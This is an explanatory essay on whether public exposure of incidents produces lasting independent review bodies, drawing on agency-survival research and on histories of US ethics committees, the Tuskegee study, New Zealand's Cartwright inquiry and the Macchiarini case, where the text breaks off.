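# Can public disclosure of AI incidents produce lasting independent review bodies?

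## What counts as disclosure, independent review and a lasting body

A review body is an organisation that judges or investigates the work of others and outlives any single case. Examples include hospital ethics committees, air accident investigators and medicines regulators. Some of the best-known review bodies grew out of scandals, but many other scandals led only to a report and a few resignations. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also sometimes cause harm, or nearly do, and the public sometimes finds out. Whether that publicity can produce an outside body that still checks AI companies ten or twenty years later depends more on politics and institutional design than on software, and most of the evidence comes from older fields.

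### Incidents and how they become public

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or some other regulated activity, caused harm or came close to causing it. Near misses count because they can reveal the same faults as disasters. They are also easier to hide, since nobody was hurt and nobody complains.

Disclosure means making an incident or misconduct public. The organisation may publish a notice itself, because a law requires one or because the story is about to come out anyway, and it then chooses the timing and wording. An employee may leak documents, at some risk to their career, and these give outsiders the best view of what managers knew. A journalist may piece the story together from many people, none of whom has to talk. Victims can describe the harm they suffered but seldom know its cause. An outside researcher can reproduce a fault in a product on sale but cannot test a system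 that the company keeps in-house. Real cases combine these routes. For example, a former government employee and a reporter together brought the Tuskegee syphilis study to the newspapers in 1972.

An exposé is a disclosure made against the organisation's wishes, usually through the press. When an organisation reports on itself, it also gives the first explanation of what went wrong, and that may remain the only explanation unless somebody outside can check it.

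### Prior review, investigation and audit

Prior review requires people to get approval before work begins. A hospital ethics committee, for example, reads the plan for a drug trial and can refuse it before the first patient enrols. An incident investigation establishes what happened and why after the event, as when investigators recover the flight recorders from a crashed airliner. An audit is a periodic outside check against stated standards. Accountants, for example, go through a company's books every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

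Each is limited in a different way. An ethics committee reviews a plan and may never see what the researchers do after approval. A crash investigator arrives only after something has gone wrong and somebody has reported it. An auditor can pass a firm that meets every standard but is dangerous in a way the standards' writers never imagined.

After a scandal, people usually first demand an investigation into what happened and who knew. An inquiry into one event disbands once it has reported, and the standing body that follows may do a different job. The Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, helped bring about a law on advance approval of research. One reason is that people want to prevent a repeat, and prior review looks most like prevention. The organisations under review are also less threatened by an annual audit against standards they helped write than by an investigator who can demand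 their emails. A third reason is that officials in a hurry choose among proposals that somebody has already drafted.

### Five questions to ask of a review body

Founders tend to call their review bodies independent. Five questions show how far the word is justified.

1. Who created it, and who can abolish it? A minister or chief executive who set up a body by decision can close it by decision. If a legislature wrote it into law, closing it normally takes another law.
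2. Who pays? Whoever controls the yearly budget can shrink a body without ever voting to end it.
3. Who appoints its members? It also matters for how long, and whether the same person can dismiss them.
4. Can it compel evidence? Without a power to demand documents, testimony and access, the body sees what the reviewed party chooses to show.
5. Can it publish without the reviewed party's consent?

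A review body's legal basis, funding and appointments mostly affect whether it survives, while the evidence it obtains and what it publishes determine how useful it is. A body that requests little evidence and publishes little may last for decades because nobody has reason to oppose it, and it may end up captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it reviews. A durable body is therefore one that survives with its powers intact after public attention has faded and governments have changed.

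### How attention turns into policy

Public attention seldom stays on one problem for long. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also optimistic that the government can fix the problem quickly. Next, people discover that the solution is expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

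Downs wrote that in that last stage, institutions founded while interest was high "almost always persist", a claim relevant to review bodies. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a 1960s anti-poverty agency that was still operating in 1972. A successor agency had replaced it by 1975.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They compared the dates with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Much of it, though, consisted of replacing existing bodies. Replacements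 made up 38 per cent of the changes in commerce in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Downs was right that government stays involved, but he was too optimistic about whether particular organisations would last. Because the data are grouped by decade, they cannot link a particular body to a particular scandal.

*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy timing. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop inside and outside government, and political conditions such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. "Policy entrepreneurs" put time and money into attaching the solution they already favour to the current problem, but most windows close before anyone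 joins the streams. There is rarely time to design a solution from scratch, so a body that emerges from a scandal will often follow a plan that somebody drafted earlier, perhaps for other reasons.

Kingdon's metaphors are loose, and DeLeo and colleagues quote a complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. The theory also has trouble explaining long periods in which nothing changes. To explain these, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses Baumgartner and Jones's concept of a "policy monopoly", meaning stable conditions that control both how an issue is defined and access to the institutions that deal with it. For example, if everyone agrees that an industry's safety is a technical matter for its own engineers, a scandal has to break that agreement before people will consider an outside body.

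A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. The visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, whereas the Three Mile Island reactor accident had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference to the accident's intangible effects and the already polarised politics of nuclear power. Birkland (1998) adds in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that, after an event, some interest groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it.

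Scholars disagree about what counts as a focusing event. Birkland later argued that Kingdon's original definition was too broad. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a prime example, while other researchers have found that it does not meet the classic definition. The dispute matters for any technology whose harms build up gradually, because many small incidents may never produce the single sudden event on which the theory depends.

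### What survives afterwards

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows US reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading and other fields after they became law. The ones that lasted broke up the old political arrangement and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center in 2021 that one warning sign is a reform whose benefits are spread thinly over many people while its losses fall heavily on a few. A review body usually fits that description, because everyone gains a little safety while a handful of firms bear the expense, delay and embarrassment. Even a popular law may not protect a body it creates. The US health reform of 2010 survived ten years of attack, but its Independent Payment Advisory Board, a cost-control body, did not. Patashnik and Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that opponents can also defeat a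 programme without repealing it, by withholding money or passing a later law that makes the earlier one ineffective.

*How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of US state referendums, offers a rival explanation of why policies last. It found no evidence that policies create their own support, and attributes their persistence to people on both sides losing interest after the vote. If the same is true of review bodies, the quiet after a scandal protects them as well as weakening them. British evidence also suggests this. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and heavy media attention strengthened the tendency. Poor performance against targets did not raise the risk of closure.

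The most useful survival figures come from *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by the political scientist David Lewis. Lewis used the official *United States Government Manual* to list administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, multilateral bodies, and educational and research institutions. Neither a change of name alone nor a transfer of the whole agency to another department counted as an ending. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59 per cent) had ended by the close of 1997. *The Wilson Quarterly*'s *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the same percentage; the 62 per cent in Lewis's article is a slip. The agencies' work usually continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions.

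Some agencies still existed in 1997, so their full lifespans were unknown. Statisticians call such cases "right-censored", and survival models use the fact that these agencies lasted at least that long. Lewis estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency which has survived so far will now end. The hazard was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. Agencies that Congress created by statute faced roughly half the hazard of those that the executive created on its own authority.

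Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, then asked which features of design went with longer lives. This list held 423 agencies, 250 of them closed, with a median duration of ten years and a mean of 14.5. The model takes the form

ln T = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + σε

where T is the agency's lifetime, each x is 1 if the agency has a given feature and 0 if not, and ε is random variation. A coefficient b therefore multiplies expected life by e to the power b. The multipliers below follow from Lewis's coefficients.

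| Feature | Coefficient | Expected life multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Outside normal review by the president's budget office | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

With Lewis's constant (2.26) and σ (1.39), these estimates give forecasts of how long an agency will last. An agency with none of the model's features has a median life of between nine and ten years and about a one-in-five chance of reaching thirty. A commission with a statute, fixed terms and party balance has a median life of about 38 years and a 57 per cent chance of reaching thirty. Only 23 agencies on the list had a party-balance rule, including the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents.

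These numbers are rough. The estimate for fixed terms is barely distinguishable from zero, and the protective features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Broad support at the founding may give an agency both a strong design and a long life, although Lewis controls for the type of work and for divided government at the founding. Lewis argues that Congress spares agencies whose decisions it likes, and that insulation from the president keeps decisions closer to what Congress wants. Fixed terms and party balance fit that explanation, since neither makes an agency legally harder to close. A larger limitation for review bodies is that many are advisory or private, so the data exclude them, and no variable records whether an agency could compel evidence or publish freely.

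### Did the scandal cause the body?

A body that appears soon after a scandal may owe little to it. One test is whether the plan existed before the exposure. Congress had been stuck on oil-spill legislation for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez spill, so the spill can explain the timing but not the idea. The spill still mattered, because a proposal that had failed for fourteen years might well have kept failing without it. But if most lasting bodies come from earlier plans, an exposé in a field without such plans is likely to achieve less.

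The other test is whether similar exposures failed to produce a lasting review body. Where they did fail, publicity was not enough, and some other difference between the cases must explain the outcome. But cases can differ in several ways at once. Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez differed both in how visible the damage was and in how divided the politics already were, and two cases cannot show which difference mattered. Pairs from the same field and period, under the same government, are better evidence.

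Both tests require cases of failure, which are easy to miss. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* examined 421 US agencies and found that only 27 had ended. As Lewis points out, Kaufman drew the sample from agencies in existence in 1923 and 1973, so it left out any that began and ended between those years. Starting from today's famous review bodies and working backwards to their scandals would repeat the mistake. Taken alone, the 175 agencies on Lewis's 2002 list that were still running at the end of 1997 would suggest a survival rate of 100 per cent. They also couldn't show whether design affected survival, since the closed agencies might have had the same features. Even Lewis's full list is too narrow for the present question, because a government manual records only agencies that were founded and omits scandals that led to no body.

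A body founded in 2026, including any created because of the July incident at the AI developer OpenAI, has existed for less than a year, so its design is the only evidence of how long it will last. Readers can already answer the five questions from its founding documents, and Lewis's figures give some idea of how well the answers predict survival. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said that the first ten years are the most dangerous for a new programme. For a body founded in 2026, that period runs to 2036 and includes at least two US presidential elections.

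## How research scandals led to ethics committees, 1953 to 1981

Research ethics committees have a much longer record than any body founded in 2026, since the first US committee began work in 1953. Its successors, institutional review boards (IRBs), still decide whether studies on people may go ahead. An IRB usually belongs to the university or hospital whose research it reviews. Hundreds of institutions already had review committees when the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in July 1972, because the agency that ran the study had made such committees a condition of its grants. Many writers nevertheless trace IRBs to the Tuskegee study.

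### The Clinical Center committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, opened a research hospital called the Clinical Center in 1953. Its scientists wanted to experiment on healthy volunteers as well as patients. *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (Rubenstein, 2012) quotes Stark, who has written a history of the committees, as saying that the early volunteers were Mennonites and Brethren who objected to the Korean War and served as research subjects instead. NIH officials thought a committee should not come between a patient and a doctor. But healthy volunteers had no such doctor, and US courts had never said clearly what researchers could do to them.

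In November 1953, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out rules for its hospital in *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953). The rules left the lead researcher in charge of each experiment but required "group consideration" of any nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure. Each institute's committee could recommend approval, changes, refusal or referral to the hospital's medical board, which had its own Clinical Research Committee. According to Frankel's *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (1972), all projects with healthy volunteers went to that central committee, but projects with patients went there only if they were referred. The committees gave advice, and the NIH director made the final decision.

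The rules named two kinds of hazard: danger to a person's life or health, and loss of a chance of cure because researchers withheld or delayed an established treatment. At the time, the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, was withholding such treatment from hundreds of men in Alabama, but the rules applied only inside the Clinical Center.

No American scandal led to this committee. The Nuremberg trial of German doctors who had experimented on prisoners was a far larger exposure, and it produced a code of ten principles in 1947 but no body to apply them. NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code in the late 1950s but gave up, largely because officials could not devise one code to fit every kind of research. Meanwhile, NIH was paying for more and more experiments at universities, where its rules did not apply. The scientists who judged grant applications had no set ethical principles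 to follow. In 1962, researchers at Boston University asked 86 departments of medicine about their practices. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a written procedure, and only two of those applied to clinical research in general.

### The Brooklyn case and the 1966 rule

James Shannon, the director of NIH from 1955 to 1968, was disturbed when a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone. The transplant failed, and Shannon believed it could not have helped the patient or taught doctors anything. Early in 1964 he had a colleague, Robert Livingston, study what NIH should require of the researchers it funded. In his report, Livingston advised NIH against setting standards, which he said would probably hold research back. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory".

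By then a case in Brooklyn had reached the press. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, and Emanuel Mandel, the director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, had arranged for patients there to be injected with cancer cells. They told the patients that the procedure was experimental but did not mention cancer. New York's licensing authorities found both doctors guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation. The Public Health Service had helped pay for the research.

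Frankel, who used NIH records and interviewed the officials involved, found that the case made the officials worry about lawsuits. At a September 1965 meeting of the National Advisory Health Council, one participant warned that the service would "look pretty bad" in court because it had no way of knowing about such problems. When a related suit reached a New York court, the hospital demanded that the service take over its defence. The service refused and the parties settled, which left open whether an agency that pays for an experiment is liable for the harm the experiment does.

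Shannon gave the council a draft resolution under which a researcher's peers would review each plan. He called "keeping the Government out of trouble" a minor responsibility and helping sound research flourish the major one. Officials also wanted to leave review to the institutions because there were tens of thousands of grants and contracts, and a national code would be either too vague or too rigid. The council adopted a version of the resolution in December 1965.

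On 8 February 1966, Surgeon General William Stewart, the head of the Public Health Service, made committee review a condition of the service's grants for research on human subjects. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) reprints the policy, which required each applicant to explain how "a committee of his institutional associates" would first review the plan. The committee had to assess the subjects' rights and welfare, how researchers would obtain consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. In July, Stewart extended the policy to training and demonstration projects and let each institution give one written assurance covering all its grants. From 1 November 1966, the service would not consider an application for research on people from an institution without an approved assurance. Committee members could have no stake in the project under review,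 but they could all be the researcher's colleagues.

### Beecher's 22 examples

Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966. It described 22 studies by researchers at prominent institutions that Beecher considered unethical. In some, according to *Harvard Magazine*, doctors withheld treatment from people with typhoid or rheumatic fever, infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, or injected live cancer cells into people who did not know what they were receiving. Beecher had also reviewed 100 consecutive articles that "an excellent journal" published in 1964 and judged 12 unethical.

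Harkness, Lederer and Wikler report in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that Beecher had first taken these concerns to the press in spring 1965, when he spoke to journalists at a Michigan conference convened by the drug company Upjohn. He presented 18 examples and called ethical breaches "almost, one fears, universal". Several leading newspapers ran the story, and some colleagues were furious that a doctor had raised the matter in public. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a paper with 50 examples before the *New England Journal of Medicine* accepted a shorter version.

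Beecher's article left out the researchers' names and the references to their papers. He told Maurice Pappworth, a British doctor who was making similar charges, that he did this to prevent criminal proceedings against the researchers. The omissions also meant that a patient could not learn from the article which hospital was responsible. Pappworth named both researchers and institutions in a 1967 book. Harkness and colleagues think that Beecher's milder approach had more immediate influence, and add that his peers saw him as part of the medical elite. Beecher thought that a conscientious researcher was a subject's best protection, and he did not favour review committees.

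Livingston's study was under way a year before Beecher's 1965 talk, and Frankel concluded that the Public Health Service was already moving towards reform. The officials Frankel interviewed had an interest in crediting themselves, but their dated memoranda support their accounts. Beecher's talk came early enough to have helped bring about the federal rules. Some accounts, including *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*, credit his later article instead, but the rules began in February 1966, four months before it appeared.

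### Buxtun's objections

The Tuskegee study began in 1932 in Macon County, Alabama. The Public Health Service recruited about 600 Black men, many of them sharecroppers, of whom nearly 400 had syphilis. Researchers told the infected men only that they had "bad blood". They offered free meals and burial expenses in return for permission to perform autopsies, because they wanted to record what syphilis does to the body. The researchers did not give the men penicillin when it became widely available in the 1940s. Officials said in 1972 that about 200 infected men had gone untreated and the others had received the best treatment of the time, but later accounts say the study offered none of the infected men proper treatment.

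Peter Buxtun joined the service's San Francisco office in 1965 to trace people with venereal disease. Much of what we know about his campaign comes from Carl Elliott's interviews for The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*. Buxtun overheard a colleague talking about a doctor in Alabama who had angered officials by giving penicillin to a man in the study. He telephoned the service's disease centre in Atlanta, which sent him about ten reports. After reading in a library about the Nuremberg trials, he wrote a report comparing the study with the German experiments. His supervisor asked not to be named in it.

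In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the service's venereal disease section, to ask whether the men knew what kind of study they were in. Brown drafted a reply saying that the men were volunteers, "completely free to leave the study at any time", but apparently never sent it. The month Buxtun wrote, the service stopped considering applications from universities that had no approved review arrangements. This new policy applied to outside institutions, so it did not cover the Tuskegee researchers, who were the service's own staff.

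Brown instead summoned Buxtun to Atlanta in March 1967. Buxtun recalled some fifty years later that John Cutler, a senior official who had worked on the study, lectured him on its importance and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun said he answered by reading aloud from one of Cutler's own reports, which said that the men would not have taken part without the offer of burial expenses. Nobody acted on Buxtun's complaint.

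He wrote again in November 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, and called an all-Black study "political dynamite". Brown did not reply, but the following spring he convened a panel that included experts from outside the service. The panel decided not to stop the study.

The service had by then introduced committee review for its own research. In *Report on Charge III*, written in 1973 for the government's inquiry into Tuskegee, Katz, Brown and colleagues wrote that the 1967 rules for in-house research did not require committees to review projects again after approving them. The Tuskegee study had begun decades before the rules, and no committee examined it until its own researchers asked for a review in 1969. The men at Tuskegee therefore had less protection than people in studies at the universities the service funded, and the only review that took place left them untreated.

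### The leak and Heller's story

Buxtun left the service in 1968 and went to law school, but kept telling friends about the study. One journalist told him over dinner to drop the subject. In 1972 he showed his documents to Edith Lederer, a young reporter at the Associated Press, who asked to copy them. Lederer passed them to Jean Heller, an investigative reporter there, during that summer's Democratic convention in Miami Beach.

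Heller described what happened next in the Associated Press' *50 years later* (2022). The Public Health Service refused to discuss the study, and doctors she approached knew nothing about it or did not believe it. Eventually, one source remembered seeing something in a small medical publication. Librarians in Washington found a journal that had been printing the study's results every few years, and when Heller took it to the service, officials talked. The *Washington Star* ran the story on 25 July 1972.

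The study had therefore never been secret. Doctors had been able to read about it for decades, and a few had protested, including Irwin Schatz of the University of Michigan. Heller's story brought the facts to people outside medicine. In it, J. D. Millar, the official then in charge of what remained of the study, admitted that withholding penicillin after the war had been a serious moral problem. The story also reported that 74 of the untreated men had been alive at the start of the year, so the wrong was continuing and had living witnesses. Beecher's article had given no names and had presented no victims whom the public could meet.

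### The panel, the hearings and the 1974 Act

A month after Heller's story, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), to which the Public Health Service belonged, appointed an advisory panel under Broadus Butler, the president of Dillard University. SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel* (2016) lists the panel's three questions: whether the study had been justified, whether it should continue, and whether existing rules protected patients. The government ended the study nearly four months after the story. The panel judged the study ethically unjustified. One member, the Yale physician and law professor Jay Katz, went further in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, writing that the researchers had not obtained the men's consent and that the men "were exploited, manipulated, and deceived".

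Katz and colleagues praised committee review but found serious faults with the existing system. The standards were vague, committees worked in isolation, and DHEW had no effective way of enforcing its policy. They urged Congress to create a permanent National Human Investigation Board with members from the public as well as the professions. The board would write detailed rules, settle disputes between researchers and committees, and publish important decisions. They wanted it outside DHEW because a department that conducted and paid for so much research could not judge that research dispassionately.

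Congress already had two proposals before it. A bill from Senator Hubert Humphrey would have created an independent board with power to stop experiments. Senator Jacob Javits proposed to write most of DHEW's existing requirements into law. Javits had followed the subject for years. *Nomination* (1965), the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's record of Stewart's 1965 confirmation hearing, includes a letter from Javits containing the advisory council's draft resolution on review.

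Senator Edward Kennedy, chair of the Senate's health subcommittee, held hearings on human experimentation in 1973. Buxtun and survivors of the study testified, and senators also heard about psychosurgery and experiments on prisoners. Kennedy wanted a permanent national board but could not get one through Congress. He settled for a temporary commission, and DHEW agreed to turn its committee policy into formal regulations, which it issued in May 1974.

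President Nixon signed the National Research Act that July. It set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and required institutions seeking Public Health Service research funds to have a review board. The law was much closer to Javits's plan than to Humphrey's. Lawmakers under pressure adopted the arrangement that officials had already tried, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

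### How an IRB works

The 1974 regulations required review boards to have at least five members from more than one profession, and barred boards made up entirely of the institution's own people. Revised regulations in 1981 required at least one member whose main concerns were not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. One person could meet both requirements. The institution chooses the members, and any member with a conflicting interest in a study must stay out of the decision.

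A researcher submits a written plan explaining what will happen to the subjects, what could go wrong and how they will give consent. The board can approve the plan, insist on changes or refuse it. Stark observed three boards and told Rubenstein that about 95 per cent of decisions were approvals with modifications. Refusals were rare, so boards influence research mainly through the changes they demand. Under the 1981 rules, a board must also review continuing studies at least once a year, and can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's managers may block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has refused.

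A board's power comes from the assurance that its institution gives the government in return for grants. The board cannot fine or prosecute anyone, but if it refuses a study, that study cannot receive federal money, and in the early 1970s the researcher had no right of appeal to the department. If the institution ignores its board, the department can withhold money from other projects too. A university with hundreds of grants therefore has good reason to side with its board, even against a famous professor.

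But such a severe penalty is hard to use for ordinary failings. Katz and colleagues quote a DHEW official who told the journalist Jessica Mitford that the department had never acted to enforce its rules in a prison. The grant rules also didn't cover privately funded research, although the Food and Drug Administration had similar rules for tests of new drugs. Many committees reviewed more than they had to. In a survey by the sociologist Bernard Barber and colleagues, 85 per cent said they reviewed all clinical research at their institution, whoever paid for it.

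### The Belmont Report and the 1981 rules

The National Commission had eleven members and worked until 1978. Its best-known work, the Belmont Report, was published in 1979 and set out three principles. Respect for persons, which underlies informed consent, means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against the likely benefit. Justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who gains from it. With the justice principle, boards could ask whether poor men with little schooling should have been the subjects at Tuskegee at all, which the earlier rules on consent and risk did not directly address.

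The Department of Health and Human Services, DHEW's successor, drew on the commission's work when it rewrote the regulations in January 1981. The new rules were more detailed about membership and consent, but they also reduced the boards' workload by exempting many surveys, interviews and studies of ordinary teaching, and by letting a single member approve certain low-risk projects.

### Did Tuskegee create the committees?

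The 1966 policy required committees, DHEW extended the requirement in 1971 to all research it funded, and Katz and colleagues counted more than 700 institutions with committees. The American Scholar is therefore wrong to repeat the usual story that the federal government had no formal rules or compulsory bodies for protecting research subjects until the Tuskegee scandal. *Use of Placebo in Supplementation Studies* is also wrong to credit the 1974 Act with establishing IRBs.

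Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors*, calls the NIH Clinical Research Committee the first ethics review board and traces how the model spread to other institutions from 1966. Stark also stresses that committees gave institutions legal protection. Judges tended to measure doctors against the accepted practice of their profession, so a hospital could defend a risky experiment more easily if a group of experts had approved it beforehand. The historian Zachary Schrag, in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), starts the story in the mid-1960s. Schrag focuses mainly on the social sciences, which officials brought under rules designed for medicine with little evidence that interviews and surveys had harmed anyone.

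The 1965 discussions at NIH support Stark's argument about the fear of lawsuits, although Shannon called it the lesser concern. Officials' fear came from the Brooklyn case, which newspapers had covered widely. Public exposure therefore did help to spread the committees, but through a case that was earlier and less famous than Tuskegee.

Heller's story stopped the study and led to a lawsuit that the government settled for $10 million. It also led to the 1974 Act, which gave the committees a basis in statute. Before then, a surgeon general or cabinet secretary could have withdrawn the policy by issuing another. Statutory agencies tended to last longer in Lewis's data. The Act legally required institutions across the country to review research if they wanted Public Health Service research money, but it did not cover all research. Earlier revelations about Brooklyn, hepatitis experiments on children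 at the Willowbrook institution and radiation treatment in Cincinnati had not led Congress to pass such a law. Tuskegee differed from them in several ways, including the government's direct role, the race of the men and the length of the study, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

### Why the committees outlasted the national bodies

The review boards outlasted the two national bodies that accompanied them. Congress gave the National Commission a list of tasks and a limited life, so it closed when it had finished. Its influence continued after it closed, partly because the Act required the department to publish its recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. *Research Implications*, a government history of the period after Tuskegee, lists a President's Commission from 1980 to 1983 and further advisory commissions after that. None became the permanent board that the Tuskegee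 panel had wanted.

DHEW set up the Ethics Advisory Board in 1978 to advise on difficult cases. Federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, required the board's approval. In 1979 the board reported that such research could be ethically acceptable. The department let the board lapse the following year, as the new President's Commission started work, but the board's approval was still required. Without a board, the government could not fund the research, and this accidental ban lasted until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

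The local committees were much harder to close. They had hundreds of separate budgets, and universities needed them to receive grants. Researchers might complain about delays, but abolishing the committees would have threatened their funding. This fits Patashnik's finding that reforms last when they give people a reason to defend them. Few people depended on the Ethics Advisory Board in that way, and its main subject was so divisive that officials had little to gain by reviving it. A permanent national board would also have taken power from the department and the universities, while local committees left most decisions with the people already making them.

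### How independent were the first IRBs?

The committees' origins explain why they have lasted and why their independence is limited. Each institution created its own committee and could reorganise it, but after 1974 it had to keep one to receive the relevant federal money. The institution also paid for the committee, so managers who wanted the grants also set the committee's budget.

Each research institution also appointed its own committee members. Under the 1966 policy, every member could be a colleague of the researcher, and even in 1981 a five-person board needed only one outsider. Federal rules set no fixed terms to protect a member who annoyed the administration. Later critics often raised this point.

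The boards had more power to obtain evidence, at least before a study began, because they could withhold approval until a researcher answered their questions. Once work was under way, they relied largely on what the researcher told them. Katz and colleagues found that committees often neglected to check on approved projects.

The rules did not require boards to publish their decisions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had proposed that committees publish anonymous case reports, as courts do, so that others could criticise their reasoning and learn from it. Katz's group adopted the idea, partly because it had struggled to find out why the 1969 reviewers had allowed the Tuskegee study to continue. The only record available was an unofficial summary that did not explain the decision.

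## Later research scandals and how the review bodies aged, 1981 to 2026

The US rules of 1981 left most ethics review to the institutions that did the research. New Zealand hospitals also relied on their own senior doctors, and in Auckland those doctors let a dangerous study run for years. After two journalists exposed it in 1987, the government moved part of the oversight outside the medical profession. Sweden made a similar change for research fraud in 2020, but two American scandals of the period led to much less change.

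### The study at National Women's Hospital

In 1966 senior doctors at National Women's Hospital approved a study by Herbert Green, an associate professor of obstetrics and gynaecology. Green believed that carcinoma in situ, a patch of abnormal cells on the cervix, seldom turned into cancer. He took only small tissue samples from some patients and then monitored their condition, instead of removing the whole abnormal area. Many of the women did not know they were in a study.

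Two colleagues, William McIndoe and Malcolm McLean, tried to convince the medical establishment that the women were in danger, according to NZHistory's *Cartwright Report condemns treatment of cervical cancer patients*. A working party of senior doctors looked into their complaints in 1975 but did not stop Green. In 1984 the two men and two co-authors published the results for 948 patients in a paper that, like the Tuskegee reports, reached few people other than doctors. Invasive cancer had developed in 22 per cent of the 131 women whose tests stayed abnormal and in 1.5 per cent of the 817 whose tests returned to normal.

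Sandra Coney and Phillida Bunkle then wrote an 18-page article for the June 1987 issue of *Metro*, an Auckland magazine, naming the hospital and the doctor and telling one patient's story. The government set up a judicial inquiry within ten days, according to Auckland Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*. The hospital could hardly have investigated itself, since the allegations implicated its board, its senior clinicians and professors at the university, as the history site *Cartwright Inquiry* notes. Silvia Cartwright, the district court judge who led the inquiry, followed a court's rules of evidence but could also investigate on her own initiative.

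Cartwright was due to report by the end of March 1988, but the work took longer than expected (*Cancer report delayed*, The Press, 1988). The government published her findings on 5 August. She upheld most of the allegations and recommended a patient advocate at the hospital and a health commissioner within the Human Rights Commission. Hospital boards had sent their responses to the health minister by September, according to the newspaper story *Boards react well to reform ideas*.

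Creating the commissioner took much longer. A Labour government introduced a bill in 1990 and lost office that year. Its National successor passed the law in 1994, creating a separate Health and Disability Commissioner instead of an official inside the Human Rights Commission. A legally binding code of patients' rights followed in 1996. One advantage of the seven-year delay was that both main parties had supported the idea by the end of it.

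Anyone can complain to the commissioner, who can investigate a doctor or hospital, publish an opinion and refer serious cases for prosecution before a tribunal. Women's Health Action, a patients' group, describes this as accountability "external to the medical profession". The office is still operating three decades later, and many people use it, partly because New Zealand's accident compensation scheme stops most injured patients from suing for damages. But most of its cases concern ordinary care, and the ethics committees that approve research have fared worse. In 2012 the government cut their number from seven to four and narrowed the range of studies they review, after a parliamentary committee looked for ways to attract more clinical trials.

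The commissioner's office has also survived a challenge to the account of why it was created. The historian Linda Bryder argued in *A History of the 'Unfortunate Experiment' at National Women's Hospital* (2009) that Green's caution reflected real medical disagreement at the time and that there had been no experiment. The patients' records make it hard to accept that there was no experiment. A 2008 study in *The Lancet Oncology* followed 143 women who had received only small biopsies, and 31 per cent developed cancer within thirty years, compared with 0.7 per cent of 593 women who had received adequate treatment at the start.

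### Macchiarini and the Karolinska Institute

Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and its partner hospital, became famous in 2011 for implanting a plastic windpipe coated with the patient's own stem cells. He operated on three patients at the hospital. Two had died by early 2014, and the third died in 2017 after years in intensive care.

Four doctors who had worked with these patients compared their medical records with Macchiarini's published papers and found that the papers described much better results. The doctors complained to the institute in 2014, and hospital managers accused them of breaching patients' privacy by reading the files. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a surgeon at another university, to investigate. In May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. In August the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled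 Gerdin and cleared Macchiarini.
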